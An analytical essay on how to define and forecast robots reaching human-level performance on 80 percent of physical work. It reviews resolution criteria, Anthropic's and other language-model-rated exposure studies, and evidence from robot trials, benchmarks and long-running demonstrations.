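"Human level" should mean the level of the median worker among people who do the task for a living and have finished their training. A novice standard would include robots that an employer might soon get rid of. Most people who now do the job would fail an expert standard. Comparing robots with most humans works for sweeping a floor but not for skilled trades. Most adults cannot wire a house, so a robot could do it better than they can and still be useless as an electrician.

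It is fairer to combine speed, hours and quality into one measure, the amount of acceptable work done per day, with separate limits only for safety and human help. Requiring the median on every measure separately would be a mistake because, if speed, care and stamina were unrelated, only one worker in eight would be above the median on all three.

Rivière and Denain pick the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, which suits a question about what "robots" can do. Requiring one robot to do everything would make the question about general-purpose machines, and a driverless lorry would earn no credit because it cannot make a bed. A task should count only if the same machine, with the same software, meets every threshold in the same trial, so one robot's speed cannot be combined with another's reliability. Picking the best robot for each task also favours workplaces full of specialised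 machines that stand idle for much of the day. This matters little on the ordinary-workplace reading but a good deal on the cost reading.

Allowing workplaces to be redesigned for robots probably changes the answer more than any other choice. In Anthropic's study, as El Español reports, robots can do 49.8 percent of physical tasks only in settings built for them, and cannot do 26.3 percent at all. That leaves about 24 percent that they can do in less controlled places. Full redesign would raise the same robots' score to about 74 percent.

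A test can also allow some changes to a site but not others. For moving a person through a large building, Rivière and Denain allow maps, QR codes and a digital link to the lifts, but not navigation beacons installed for the robot. On the ordinary-workplace reading, a sensible limit is the kind of change an employer would make for a new member of staff, such as labelling shelves or clearing a walkway, plus simple digital links. Testers should also choose the sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that companies installing early picking arms in warehouses chose easy positions between two horizontal conveyors and skipped the vertical sorting racks. Success at those positions was little evidence that the arms could work elsewhere in the building.

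### How existing questions set the bar

Rewording a question can change forecasts by decades. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for fully automating all occupations. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task 69 years before they could do every job. The gap probably has more to do with how people respond to the two phrases than with technology.

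Matthew Barnett's question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, sets unusually specific criteria. The robot must exist before 1 January 2030, work in a variety of homes and do at least five complete chores. Its results must be at least as good as most people's, but it may take up to five times as long. It may fail no more than 5 percent of the time on average, where a failure is any error that a person would have to fix.

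These numbers are still open to interpretation. At five chores a day, a 5 percent failure rate means a failure about every four days. If the rate is an average across chores, a robot could fail 1 percent of the time at four chores and 21 percent of the time at the fifth. The list also has six groups of chores, such as cleaning and laundry, each with several examples, and it is unclear whether an example like vacuuming counts as a complete chore. If it does, five kinds of cleaning would be enough. Otherwise, the robot could leave out only one group, such as cooking or pet care. The time limit suits a home where the owner is out all day. In a workplace, a robot that took the full time allowed would produce half a worker's daily output even if it ran for 20 hours.

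Traders on Manifold have argued mostly about price and availability. One wanted the robot to cost no more than hiring people for five years. Another replied that the criteria set no price limit and do not require the robot to be on sale, while a third took the phrase about user satisfaction to imply that customers must have the robot. Barnett reserves the right to use his discretion, so the market's probability, 49 percent at one point, reflects traders' expectations about both robots and his ruling.

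Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes a physical test in its question about the first general AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the wording as of March 2026, when about 1,800 forecasters had a median date of September 2032. A single software system, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car or something equivalent. One demonstration is enough, so a developer whose robot succeeded an average of once in 100 tries would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The test is also narrow, because a machine that fits small parts together on a table might be unable to carry a sofa downstairs. The same system must also pass a two-hour conversation test and other non-physical tests, so the median date is not a forecast for robots alone.

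Commercial scales of autonomy avoid the problem of the single success. Knuhtsen and colleagues define five levels:

- Level 0 covers pre-programmed motion.
- Level 1 covers picking up items that lie in varying positions.
- Level 2 covers moving through the open world.
- Level 3 covers simple, low-skill handling.
- Level 4 covers delicate work that depends on force, such as starting a screw on its thread.

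The levels are based on commercial viability, so a robot has to be reliable and then productive enough to justify its price. Rivière and Denain's highest category, production deployment, similarly requires proven economic value. This mixes two readings of "human level". A robot that did a job perfectly at twice a worker's cost would pass on the ordinary-workplace reading but might never count as viable. The levels also describe kinds of skill rather than amounts of work, so reaching Level 3 does not correspond to any percentage of physical hours.

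For vaguer questions, such as what fraction of labour will be automated by 2035, some question writers ask a panel of judges for their best estimate when the date arrives. A panel can deal with cases that no rule anticipated, but forecasters must predict the judges as well as the robots, and the judges' standards may shift as robots become familiar. Naming the panel in advance, giving it worked examples and taking the median of separate votes would reduce both problems. Panels are best used only to settle disputes about how written rules apply.

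### Model resolution criteria

The criteria below apply to paid physical work in the United States, using a fixed list of tasks from 2026 weighted by hours. Missing tasks need to be added to that list first. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* describes TaskNet, a Stanford project based on interviews with 132 workers in six occupations. O\*NET, a standard occupation list, covered 79 percent of the tasks that other workers reported, while the list from the interviews covered 89 percent. Workers in the largest physical occupations should therefore be interviewed before tasks are sampled.

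Testers then draw 400 tasks at random, with each task's chance of selection proportional to its hours, so that every task drawn counts equally. If the true share is 80 percent, the sample result will usually be within four percentage points of it. If the true share is 78 percent, the sample result would still reach the 80 percent threshold about one time in six, so the testers should publish the margin of error with the verdict.

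A body with no stake in any robot company runs the tests. Developers may enter any robot, and the testers may enter any robot on sale, but the testers choose the sites and objects. A task with no robot entered counts as a failure. A panel of seven, appointed in advance, rules on disputes by majority vote.

| Reading | What counts | Test or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | One robot finishes at least 95 of 100 consecutive jobs to the trade's normal standard, without help, taking at most ten times as long as a typical worker | Any setting, including a fenced cell built around the robot |
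| Ordinary-workplace | One robot matches a typical worker's daily output of acceptable work and meets the job's deadlines, with no more serious errors or injuries; human help stays below 5 percent of the labour replaced | 20 working days in each of ten unfamiliar workplaces, with success in at least nine; injury records from robots in service |
| Cost | The robot passes the ordinary-workplace test, and each acceptable job costs no more than it does with a worker | Prices open to any buyer, with installation, repairs, energy, idle time and human help included |
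| Use | Robots' share of all hours of physical work | Audited records from a random sample of employers and households that hire workers, with robot output converted into human hours and helpers' time subtracted |

The question resolves yes on the first three readings if at least 80 percent of the sampled tasks pass, and on the use reading if robots' share of the hours reaches 80 percent.

Acceptable evidence is a record of every attempt, including failures and human help, or audited records from robots in service that meet the same conditions. Promotional videos do not count because, as Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out, a video may show the only success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do.

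Testers must also keep the robot's hardware and software unchanged throughout a trial. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, a pair of robot arms stood up three bottles in five of ten attempts. With new control software and the same AI model, they succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. If such a change came halfway through a trial, the combined results would not show how well either version performs. Even after ten successes in ten attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is above about 74 percent.

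The deadline also needs an exact date, since the first day of 2035 is about eight years from December 2026 and the last day about nine. Barnett's "before January 1st, 2030" is unambiguous, as are deadlines such as "by the end of August 2026" in *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of published predictions. The model deadline is 31 December 2035. For the first three readings, the robot has to exist in its final version on that day, and for the cost reading it has to be on sale, although testers may finish their trials during 2036. The use reading covers all of 2035, because a single month could miss planting or harvest. A forecaster who prefers the start of the year can keep the same rules but use a deadline of 1 January 2035 and employers' records from 2034.

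## Scoring all physical tasks against the robots of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three research groups published estimates of how much work machines could take over, each using a language model as the judge. Only Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* estimates the share of physical work that robots can do. For the United States, it puts the share at 74 percent on the purpose-built reading, which includes tasks that robots can do only in a setting built around them. Excluding those tasks lowers the share to about 24 percent, which is the most that the study supports on the ordinary-workplace reading.

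### How Anthropic rated the tasks

In their study, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff started from O\*NET's 19,000 tasks. They used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to judge what robots can do, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, a Swedish news report. Each physical task received a level from E0 to E3, based on how much control over its surroundings a robot would need. Tasks that would require extensive rebuilding of the workplace received lower levels than tasks a robot could start doing in the workplace as it is.

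The researchers then weighted each task by how much time workers in its occupation spend on it and by how many people the occupation employs (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). The results are therefore shares of working hours, the measure that best fits the forecasting question.

| Level | Where robots can do the task | Share of all working hours | Share of physical hours |
|---|---|---|---|
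| E0 | Nowhere yet | about 12% | 26.3% |
| E1 | Only in a setting built for the robot, such as an assembly line | about 23% | 49.8% |
| E2 | In a structured human workplace, such as a warehouse | about 10% | about 22% |
| E3 | In an unstructured place, such as a public street | about 1% | about 2% |

Levels E1 to E3 add up to 73.7 percent of physical hours, or 34 percent of all working hours. E2 and E3 make up 23.9 percent of physical hours. The rest, about two-thirds of the work credited to robots, is at level E1 and depends on somebody rebuilding the workplace.

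Tasks that involve similar movements can end up at different levels. Robots can pick up and place goods, pack containers, inspect products, attach labels and seal parcels in a warehouse set up for them. Restocking a shop shelf also consists of moving goods, but Dagens PS reports that it can be harder for a robot. Customers stand in the aisles and put products back in the wrong place, and the owner can't fence off the shelves during opening hours.

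The table shows that robots need another 6.3 percentage points to reach 80 percent on the purpose-built reading. All of these must come from E0, so robots would have to master nearly a quarter of the work that they cannot now do anywhere. According to El Español, robots cannot do E0 tasks because they lack fine motor skills or the ability to adjust their balance. The ordinary-workplace reading requires far more. Even if robots could do every E1 task in workplaces made for people, their share would rise only to 73.7 percent, and they would still need the same part of E0.

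### Which jobs scored high and low

Anthropic also combines the task ratings into an exposure score for each occupation, from 0 to 3. Taxi drivers have the highest score, 2.2, among occupations with at least 20,000 workers. The rest of the top ten, as Dagens PS lists them, are:

- operators of farm machinery
- drivers of light trucks
- shuttle drivers and chauffeurs
- operators of forklifts and industrial tractors
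- operators of paving machines and rollers
- refuse collectors
- delivery drivers who also sell goods
- recycling workers
- machine operators in surface mines

Eight of the ten occupations consist largely of operating a vehicle or another mobile machine. The other two get their scores from robots that sort waste and automated systems that empty bins. Excluding self-driving vehicles from the definition of a robot would therefore remove much of the work at E2 and E3.

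Anthropic finds that robots can do little nursing or general repair work, even in highly controlled surroundings. Both jobs need dexterity. Nurses also have to touch patients and deal with them as people, and mechanics often don't know what they will find when they open a machine. A conveyor and fixed racks can make warehouse work easier for a robot, but rebuilding a hospital ward or a garage around a robot would not remove the difficulties of nursing or repair.

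An occupation's score isn't the percentage of its work that robots can do. If the score is the time-weighted average level of an occupation's tasks, a job with every task at E1 would score 1, and so would a job with a third of its time at E3 and the rest at E0. On the purpose-built reading, robots could do all of the first job and a third of the second. On the ordinary-workplace reading, they could do none of the first and up to a third of the second.

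최 reports that robots can do 97 percent of the tasks in hand packing, yet packers are not among the ten highest-scoring occupations. This is probably because robots need controlled surroundings for much of that work, which lowers the score but not the percentage. For the 80 percent question, a forecaster should use the hours at each level rather than the occupation scores.

Workers in highly exposed jobs earn an average of $22.88 an hour, against $52.97 for those in unexposed jobs, according to El Español. This suggests that robots' share would be lower if tasks were weighted by pay instead of hours. But the figures cover the whole workforce, including many unexposed workers in well-paid desk jobs, so they can't be used to estimate how much lower robots' share of physical work would be.

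### How well the robots had to perform

The four levels describe a robot's surroundings. They do not distinguish a robot that works at human speed from one that takes five times as long, or one that fails once a year from one that fails every hour. So how close the 74 percent comes to "human level" depends on what Claude counted as doing a task.

The study's treatment of cleaning suggests that Claude did not require robots to work at human speed. Dagens PS reports that robot cleaners cost more than human cleaners partly because they are often slower and can do only some parts of the job. If slowness raises a robot's cost in the study's calculations, the study must already have credited the robot with the task. This sensibly separates capability from cost, but it means that a task can count towards the 74 percent even if a robot produces much less in a day than a worker.

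An occupation's credit can also come from several machines, as in welding. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but 최 notes that a welder's job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality. Dagens PS reports that welding robots need other technology for the work around the weld. An occupation can therefore score a high percentage even if no single machine could replace the worker.

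The ratings also call for caution because they are based on demonstrations, and a demonstration may be a single success. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) describes Anthropic's measure as a score of whether robots demonstrated today can perform each task. The model resolution criteria for the purpose-built reading are stricter and require a robot to finish 95 of 100 consecutive jobs. If a fifth of the credited hours failed that test, robots' share would fall from 74 to 59 percent.

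The gap is probably larger on the ordinary-workplace reading, which requires a robot to match a worker's daily output and reliability for weeks at a time. A robot that can move goods in an existing warehouse qualifies for E2, but it might move too few per shift to replace anyone. The 24 percent is probably an upper limit for this reading, unless Claude was too strict about which tasks need a special setting.

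### The other 80 percent

Anthropic's figure of about 80 percent is for work exposed to robots or language models, including desk work. It is easy to confuse with the 80 percent in the forecasting question, which covers only physical work.

El Español reports that language models alone expose around 50 percent of work, and that adding robots raises the total to 81 percent. Robots can do 34 percent of all work, so the two technologies overlap on only about three percentage points. In transport and logistics, language models alone expose less than 15 percent of the work, but the two together expose about 90 percent.

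The combined figure could rise to about 88 percent without any progress in robotics if language models became able to do all non-physical work. It is useful for studying the whole labour market, but not for forecasting how much physical work robots can do.

### Ranking occupations by the abilities they need

Sartor and colleagues, at MIT and New York University, asked instead which occupations depend most on the abilities that robotics researchers are trying to build. They used Google's Gemini model to extract robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents. After merging duplicates, they had 16 capabilities, including grasping, sensing touch and moving over ground.

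Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how closely each capability is related to each of the 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as manual dexterity and oral expression, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs five times in each of four roles (robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and workplace safety inspector). The researchers averaged the 20 ratings and divided the average by 4 to get a number between 0 and 1. The sum of the 16 numbers for one ability is *R*, its total relatedness to robotics.

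O\*NET also records how important each ability is in an occupation, on a scale up to 5, and what level of the ability the work requires, on a scale up to 7. The occupation's raw exposure is the average *R* of its abilities, weighted by both:

raw exposure = Σ(*R* × importance/5 × required level/7) ÷ Σ(importance/5 × required level/7)

The last step turns raw exposure into a standard score:

exposure = (raw exposure − average across occupations) ÷ standard deviation across occupations

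For example, an economy might have two occupations, packer and teacher, and two abilities, manual dexterity with an *R* of 10 and oral expression with an *R* of 3. For the packer, dexterity has an importance of 4 and a required level of 3.5, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while oral expression has a weight of 0.1. The packer's raw exposure is (10 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 8.6. The teacher has the weights reversed and gets 4.4. The average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 2.1, so the packer's final score is +1 and the teacher's is −1.

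If both values of *R* were half as large, raw exposure would fall to 4.3 for the packer and 2.2 for the teacher. The average and the standard deviation would also halve, so the final scores would still be +1 and −1. The average occupation scores zero whether robotics is relevant to nearly all work or to very little of it, so scores like these cannot be converted into a percentage of physical work.

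Raw exposure would not provide one either, because it measures whether a robot capability and a human ability concern the same thing, regardless of how good robots are at it. The pairing of in-hand manipulation with finger dexterity received the maximum rating of 1, even though robots' lack of fine motor skill puts many tasks at E0 in Anthropic's study.

This probably explains some of the differences between the two rankings. Both place operators of forklifts, paving machines and surface-mining equipment near the top. But Sartor and colleagues rank pile-driver operators first among 774 occupations, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand, with airline pilots 14th. None of these four is in Anthropic's top ten, although the cut-off of 20,000 workers may have excluded the smallest occupations. University teachers of various subjects and telemarketers fill most of the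 bottom places. The scores run from −2.38 to 2.11.

Removing any one capability from the list leaves the ranking largely unchanged. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound on where automation could affect work if new AI methods let robots generalise as their developers hope. The index also doesn't distinguish work that robots would take over from work they would help a person do. It could help a forecaster guess which occupations would be affected if robotics goes well, but it does not measure how close robots are to 80 percent on any of the four readings.

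### The same task in different countries

Anthropic's percentages apply to the United States. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) examined how far such ratings apply to other countries. They had a language model judge 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 economies, about 2.3 million judgements in all. A task counts as exposed in a country if currently available technology could take over a meaningful part of the labour it requires there and doing so would make economic sense.

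The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. When the model judged tasks under local conditions instead of American ones, 43.2 percent of the judgements changed from exposed to not exposed in low-income economies, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income economies. The ranking of occupations by exposure typically has a correlation of 0.95 with the American ranking in high-income countries, but 0.76 in low-income ones.

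These differences between countries matter most if a worldwide forecast is about robots' cost or use rather than their capability, because low wages do not make a robot less capable. The Atlas includes economic conditions in its definition of exposure, so much of the difference between countries may come from wages, machinery and infrastructure. Consistent with this, Garg and colleagues found in their analysis of the model's explanations that suitable machinery, digital records and connected systems made a task more likely to count as exposed, while reliance on local knowledge or trusted relationships made it less likely.

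The exposed tasks include office work done by software. The Atlas assigns each exposed task to a main type of technology, and "physical execution" accounts for about 5 percent of them in low-income countries and about 25 percent in high-income ones. If a country had China's total share of exposed tasks and a high-income country's mix of technologies, physical machines would be the main route to automation for about 15 percent of all its tasks. Anthropic's 34 percent is more than twice that figure, and its 11 percent for E2 and E3 is somewhat below it.

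That comparison is rough because the Atlas counts tasks equally while Anthropic weights them by hours, and because physical work that depends mainly on planning or control may be classified under another type of technology. The Atlas is also looser in one respect, because it can count a task as exposed when a machine does only part of the labour or makes the worker more productive. Still, a lower figure is to be expected from a measure that excludes factories nobody would pay to build.

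### How far to trust an AI judge

All three studies rely on a language model's judgments because nobody can test robots on 19,000 tasks. Collecting many ratings, as Sartor and colleagues did with 20 per pair, reduces random variation. But as Garg and colleagues point out, agreement across models and prompts can come from shared errors. Language models learn about robots largely from text, in which companies describe their successes more often than their failures. If this leads a model to overrate robots, its repeated ratings would probably all be too high.

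Outside evidence is a better check. Garg and colleagues compared their ratings with surveys of the technology that firms use, and tested each prediction on a country they had left out when fitting the model. In 11 of 12 countries, country-specific ratings were better than fixed industry ratings at predicting how advanced firms' technology was, with errors 12.6 percent smaller overall. Adding the country-specific ratings to other information also improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. In manufacturing, countries with more exposure to physical execution also use more industrial robots.

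These results are good evidence that the ratings contain information about countries and industries, but weaker evidence that they do so for single tasks. When Garg and colleagues compared their ratings with how people in 95 countries use Claude, the association was only about 0.02 for individual tasks, but 0.19 for broader work activities. Neither number concerns robots, but they suggest that a total over thousands of tasks is more reliable than the rating of any one task.

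Even a strong correlation with robot use would leave the 74 percent largely untested, because the correlation would stay the same if a judge doubled every country's exposure to physical execution. Anthropic's finding that jobs with higher exposure had larger falls in wages and employment over the past 50 years has the same limitation, because it compares jobs with one another. Lyu and Thompson (October 2026) find that AI judges rank occupations well but get the level wrong. The ranking is enough for many economic studies, but a forecast about 80 percent depends on the level.

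Suppose that Claude put a random fifth of the hours in each group on the wrong side of a boundary. At the boundary between E0 and E1, 5.3 percentage points of physical work that it rejected would be possible for robots in a purpose-built setting, and 10 points that it accepted would not. The true share possible in such a setting would then be 69 percent instead of 74. At the boundary between E1 and E2, 10 points would move up to E2 and 4.8 would move down to E1, raising E2's share from 24 percent to 29. The errors do not cancel because E1 is about twice as large as the groups on either side of it.

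A consistent bias would distort the estimate more. If Claude wrongly accepted a fifth of the E1 hours and wrongly rejected nothing, the true purpose-built share would be 64 percent. For robots to have passed 80 percent already, Claude would need to have wrongly rejected nearly a quarter of the E0 hours without wrongly accepting any others.

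## Checking the scores against robots that have been tested

Trials of real robots cover far fewer tasks than Anthropic's ratings, but they can show how often a robot succeeds, how long it takes and how much help it needs. Under the purpose-built reading, they support much of the credit that robots get for moving and sorting things. There is much less evidence under the ordinary-workplace reading.

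### How a demonstration can mislead

Much of the public evidence is video that a robot's maker chose to publish. Editing can remove pauses and mistakes or make the robot look faster. Rivière and Denain could only roughly estimate how slowly a robot from the start-up SkildAI put earphones into their case, because the video's playback speed kept changing. Videos of robots tidying bedrooms often ran at up to ten times real speed.

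It is harder to tell whether a robot has already practised with an object. When a Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that the company had trained it on that particular lock, so the same robot might fail on a different one.

People may also do the hardest part of the job. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, helps assemble a shelf by holding planks in position, but a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles for the gripper. In demonstrations of Zippy, a cooking robot, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

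Another form of help is the reset between attempts, when somebody usually has to put the objects back in their starting positions. Reports of robot trials often leave this labour out. If a helper spends 15 seconds laying each shirt flat for the robot, they could perhaps have folded it in the same time. Resets also hide the effect of mistakes, because in a real shift a dropped plate is still on the floor when the next job starts.

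These questions help in reading a video or a trial report:

- Is the footage continuous, and does it run at real speed?
- How many attempts did the robot make, and how many did it finish?
- Who chose the objects and the room, and had the robot trained on them?
- Did anyone steer the robot, step in or prepare the materials?
- Who put things back between attempts, and how long did it take?
- Did the robot do the whole job or only the part on camera?
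- What happened after a mistake?
- Who ran the trial, and do they sell the robot?

It is sensible to assume the worse answer when a company does not give one, since companies have every reason to publish good numbers.

### Epoch AI's verdicts on 14 tasks

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain placed 14 tasks in five stages.

| Stage | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
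| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the required abilities, fairly reliably, in controlled surroundings | Sorting parcels; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
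| Pilot | Real use in a limited area or role | Taking a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Commercial use with proven value, safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

Robots were doing real work in four of the 14 tasks. This fraction is not an estimate of the share of all physical work they could do, because Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly for having enough demonstrations to judge. That excludes work that nobody has tried to give to a robot.

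Warehouse picking had the best results of any handling task. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability was above 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles each item at close to human speed, though in an area without people. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, appears to be faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

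Parcel sorting was two stages behind. In an uncut one-hour video, a humanoid from Figure turned parcels so a scanner could read their barcodes. It was over 95 percent reliable but about four times slower than an average worker, and Figure did not show it handling other types of parcel.

Robots' success with cables depended heavily on how easily they could reach the socket. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100 percent success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99 percent reliability. But no robot had attempted to wire a PC, where the case restricts movement and vision.

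Robots can do much worse at a task when the objects are less tidy. A Google DeepMind robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations succeeded 70 percent of the time on an easy version of a shoe-lacing task. On a messier version, it succeeded only 40 percent of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

Robots were furthest from being able to assemble furniture and cook. Apart from Berkeley's shelf assembly, they had not shown they could handle screws and brackets or follow a plan through many steps. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

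Laundry results varied with the item. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with 99.4 percent success. Its reported speed was about 60 percent of a person's. It averaged one napkin every 1.7 minutes, so a person would need about a minute for each. That seems slow, so either the fold was elaborate or the speed figure leaves out some of the time.

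DYNA's commercial work is stronger evidence. Its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99 percent met the quality standard. This would probably satisfy the purpose-built reading for towels, but it is weak evidence that a robot could fold a basket of mixed clothes.

In navigation, wheeled robots had been delivering food in parts of Japan for nearly two years, though such robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. The underwater drone Hydrus inspects sites up to 300 metres deep. Rivière and Denain estimate that such drones are well over 99 percent reliable, but they inferred this from years of commercial use because the makers publish no official figures.

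Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, although those already in warehouses were much closer to human speed. Rivière and Denain were less concerned about speed than about robots' failure to transfer their skills to new objects and places. Among the six household tasks, only folding laundry and tidying bedrooms had good evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it did almost as well as a model trained in those same new homes, though it often needed more than one try. Another of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

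### Holson's challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that folding laundry happens to suit current methods and that success at it does not mean robots can learn everything else. Holson proposed a harder test of hand skills, made up of 15 household tasks in five groups, with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal in each group.

Many of the tasks test a known weakness of robot hands. To make a peanut butter sandwich, a robot has to pick up a knife and adjust its grip until it can scoop and spread. According to IEEE Spectrum's description, the gold-medal key task is even harder because the robot must find the right key on a ring and line it up without putting the keys down.

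Robots met nearly all the challenges within three months, though Holson had expected that to take about a year and a half. He had also thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

Many of the results came from one company, Physical Intelligence. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how its robots earned gold medals for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan, and silver medals for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The company adapted its existing robot foundation model to each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. An ordinary vision-language model with no previous robot training completed none of the tasks after training on the same data. This is good evidence that broad robot training makes new skills much easier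 to teach.

The medals are weaker evidence that the robots can do the tasks reliably. On average, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. A medal requires only one successful video, and a robot that succeeds 52 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. The model criteria for the purpose-built reading require 95 finished jobs out of 100.

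Some conditions were also easier than Holson intended. The robot picked the key up from a table instead of receiving it in its gripper, and for some tasks the company used fixed arms instead of a mobile robot. The robot's hardware made two gold-medal tasks impossible. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the company did not count as a success.

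Holson then published 15 harder challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* and noted that four from the first list were still unsolved, including the shirt and the orange. Several new tasks require speed or force, such as catching a thrown egg and hammering a nail flush with the wood. Others require finer finger control, such as sorting five playing cards while holding them. Because readers suspected that cleaning robots were only waving a sponge around, one task requires removing a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue.

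The rules still allow a robot to take ten times as long as a person, which gives it 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Videos may be sped up but must have no cuts. Even an uncut video could show the only success in many attempts.

Public competitions give companies less control over which attempts people see. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). More than 2,000 robots competed in 50 events, up from about 500 in 25 events a year earlier. Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thought some of the more mundane events better showed how humanoids will eventually help people.

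### Benchmarks from 2026

Results are usually much worse when a robot has not trained on the task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026) tested five general robot models in simulation without training them on its tasks. The tasks required everyday judgement, such as deciding where to grasp an object or how to reach one that is partly hidden. None of the models succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task.

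Models with different designs also tended to fail in the same ways. If that is true more widely, a forecaster who picks the best robot for each task will gain less than expected, because all the robots will be weak at the same things. However, the 30 percent limit is probably too pessimistic for the best robots of December 2026. Three of the five models were Physical Intelligence versions older than the one that attempted Holson's tasks. The ordinary-workplace reading also allows some practice on site, which these models did not get.

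Household robots score even lower in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the survey's finding that robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks. This is consistent with DYNA's 99 percent on towels, because a company can train a robot for months on one product, while a broad household test includes many tasks that nobody has prepared the robot for. For the 80 percent question, the broad test is the better guide to what robots can do without preparation, and the towel result shows what preparation can achieve.

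Tests on real robots are slower and more expensive, so they usually involve few attempts. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones on three types of robot. Each control model gets ten attempts at each real task, or 180 in all, with a standard layout, lighting and reset procedure. A non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding.

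Experts also operate the same robots remotely for comparison. If an operator can do a task with those arms and cameras, the hardware is good enough and the software is the problem. But ten attempts are too few to measure a robot's success rate on a single task precisely. A robot with a true success rate of 70 percent will succeed nine or ten times out of ten in about 15 percent of such tests. Standard conditions make comparisons between models fairer, but they don't show how a robot would cope in an unfamiliar workplace. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier work that existing models become less reliable outside familiar, controlled conditions.

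RoboArena, a community-run service, has volunteers compare two control models at a time and turns the results into ratings like those of chess players. This reduces the number of expensive trials, as It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. Like Sartor and colleagues' exposure scores, the ratings are only relative. They are also open to abuse. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to assess models often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

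More public tests are due at a conference in California from 6 to 9 December 2026. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans for humanoid challenges there, with the US standards agency NIST among the partners.

### Long runs and paying customers

The clearest progress since Epoch AI's review is in parcel sorting. On 13 May 2026, Figure began a live broadcast of its humanoids placing parcels barcode-down on a conveyor belt. The company had planned an eight-hour shift but kept going.

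| Time since the start | Parcels sorted | Average time per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 28,000 | about 3.1 seconds |
| 52 hours | 65,300 | 2.9 seconds |
| 64 hours | over 80,000 | about 2.9 seconds |

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, puts the human average at about three seconds per parcel, according to VnEconomy's *Robot hình người tự phân loại 65.000 bưu kiện*. By that standard, the robots had reached human speed on a task where Rivière and Denain had found them four times slower. Some of the apparent speedup may be due to Adcock and Epoch AI assuming different speeds for a human worker. Even so, 52 hours at a steady pace is much stronger evidence than a one-hour video.

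The robots took turns, and each signaled for a replacement after three or four hours as its battery ran down. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that they could also reset themselves when stuck or leave for maintenance, and that Figure said nobody was steering them. Taking turns is acceptable under the purpose-built reading, but it matters under the cost reading because filling one worker's position requires several robots.

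The setting was easier than a real sorting centre. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports that the belt ran in a loop inside Figure's own building and returned the same parcels to the robots. If the loop held 500 parcels, each would have come round about 160 times. Figure had also shown the same task almost a year earlier, as critics pointed out in Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад*, so the broadcast is little evidence that the robots' skills transfer to other tasks.

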